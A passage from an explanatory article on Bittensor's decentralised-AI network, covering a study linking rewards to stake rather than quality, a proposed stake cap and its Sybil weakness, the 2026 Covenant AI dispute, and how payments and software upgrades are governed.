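| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
| Workers | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

They conclude that Bittensor pays participants more for wealth than for quality. For validators, the link between stake and pay is real but partly deliberate, since the formula pays a validator with twice the stake about twice as much for the same scores. The evidence is weaker for workers. Their own stake is not part of their pay formula, and the correlation may arise because well-paid workers accumulate tokens.

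The measure of performance is also a poor guide to quality. For workers, it is the share of their total score that remains after clipping. In the example, A's figure is 53% because one validator disagreed with the others. A useless worker gets 100% if every validator gives it the same very low score. For validators, it measures agreement with the median, so a validator that successfully copies the others gets a very high figure.

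Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised-AI company, so they have an interest in finding fault with a competitor. However, their data come from a public ledger, so others can check the calculations. A bigger limitation is that the data end on 12 February 2025, the day before a redesign gave every subnet its own token. Lui and Sun expected this to change the distribution of power, but no later study appears to have repeated their measurements. According to Bittensor's release notes for July 2026, nearly half of all TAO was staked on the root network, which spans all the subnets, but the notes do not give the number of holders.

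### Would a cap on stake help?

Lui and Sun propose ignoring any part of a wallet's stake above the 88th percentile, the level that 88% of wallets do not exceed. In their simulation, this raised the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. They also tested concave weighting, in which votes grow more slowly than stake, but it made the required coalition only two to three times as large.

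Under both methods, a holder can gain votes by splitting tokens among several wallets, which is a Sybil attack. With a cap of 100, one wallet with 1,000 tokens has 100 votes, but ten wallets with 100 tokens each have 1,000 votes in total. If votes equal the square root of stake, 100 tokens give 10 votes in one wallet and 20 when split equally among four. Registration fees and the limited number of places make splitting more expensive, but a large holder may still afford it. The simulation kept the existing wallets unchanged, so it does not show how large holders would respond to a cap.

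### The dispute with Covenant AI

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. According to The Block, its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the network and had punished the company. Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, shutting down their infrastructure, removing the team's power to moderate its discussion channels, and timing large token sales to pressure the company. TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of the announcement.

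Steeves replied the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, using Bittensor's term for newly issued tokens. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that he admitted selling some of Covenant's subnet tokens because its subnets were not running. He said his sales affected their payments just as anyone else's would, and that he had sold less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that he described as honest criticism, but said he did not know what the claim about infrastructure meant.

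In both accounts, Steeves sold tokens, and his explanation implies that the sales affected Covenant's income. The accounts differ on the size and purpose of the sales. Steeves did not answer the broader charge that he controlled the three people who could change Bittensor's software.

Covenant's side also faced accusations. *Locked Stake & Conviction*, published by the pro-Bittensor site TAO Daily, accused the departing founder of selling subnet tokens worth 37,000 TAO, or about $11 million at $300 per TAO. At the time, an owner who left a subnet could still collect 18% of its new tokens.

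### Who controls the payments?

Steeves could have been right that he had no direct way to stop payments, but there were other ways to reduce them. Before February 2025, the 64 largest validators decided how to divide new TAO among the subnets. A redesign that month made trading in subnet tokens the main influence, so a large holder could reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes a July 2026 change that tied each subnet's share directly to its average token price and reduced the share of any subnet that destroyed its workers' pay.

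Validators can cause that destruction by giving their whole score to the owner's account, and the owner does not receive the money. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)* describes this as the traditional way to punish harmful subnets. Validators must coordinate to do this, and a group with most of a subnet's stake could also use it against an honest subnet.

The July upgrade also let token holders challenge a subnet's ownership. Holders can lock tokens in support of an account, and their support grows the longer the tokens stay locked. At first, the leading account could take over a subnet more than a year old once total support exceeded 10% of the subnet's tokens. TAO Daily had earlier reported a plan to apply the rule first to Covenant's three subnets. In August, Bittensor changed the threshold so that a single account must reach 18%. At the July growth rate, a challenger would have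 to lock about 28% of the tokens to reach that threshold in 43 days. The current owner's support counts in full immediately, which makes a takeover easier to resist. The rules now allow an absent owner to be replaced, but they also allow a rich newcomer to take over a subnet by buying and locking enough tokens.

Owners also gained power in October 2026, when Bittensor let them change the split of their subnet's payments once a week. They can raise their own share from 18% to as much as 33%, but workers must get at least 33%.

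Large validators also regained some influence over the money. Since the summer of 2026, validators on the root network have been able to choose which subnet tokens to hold with their delegators' earnings. Before the launch, an investment company called Yuma, which shares its name with the consensus method, warned about the change. Its concerns, listed in TAO Daily's *Yuma Weighs In on Root Reborn's Design*, included validators favouring subnets whose tokens they already own and subnet operators paying validators secretly. Bittensor capped each subnet holding at one sixteenth of the total, but this does not prevent secret payments.

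### Who can change the software?

All of these rules depend on software that three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, can change. Bittensor's *Governance* confirms that the three keys belong to the Opentensor Foundation, which has overseen the network. This supports Dare's claim that control over upgrades was centralised, but it does not show that Steeves personally directed the keyholders.

The July upgrade added a check that the keyholders sign exactly the program that the public release process produced. The check makes secret changes harder but gives validators and token holders no veto. Bittensor also removed the code for the senate, an older body in which leading validators could vote, so by mid-2026 there was no on-chain voting.

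In May, TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet* reported that Steeves planned to introduce on-chain governance that summer and eventually dissolve the foundation. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August, describes a system with two stages:

1. A group of up to 20 approved members submits proposals, and at least two of the three Triumvirate members must agree within seven days.
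2. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to object. Half of the seats go to leading subnet owners and half to leading validators on the root network. A proposal takes effect automatically unless at least 51% vote against it.

If a different person filled every seat, stopping a change would take 17 votes. The reviewers could not make a change that the Triumvirate opposed, and the second stage provides no check until the seats are filled. Bittensor's release notes list upgrades up to October 2026, but not the launch of this system. In the meantime, the keyholders also have power over Yuma itself, including the rule that half of the stake is enough to set a benchmark.
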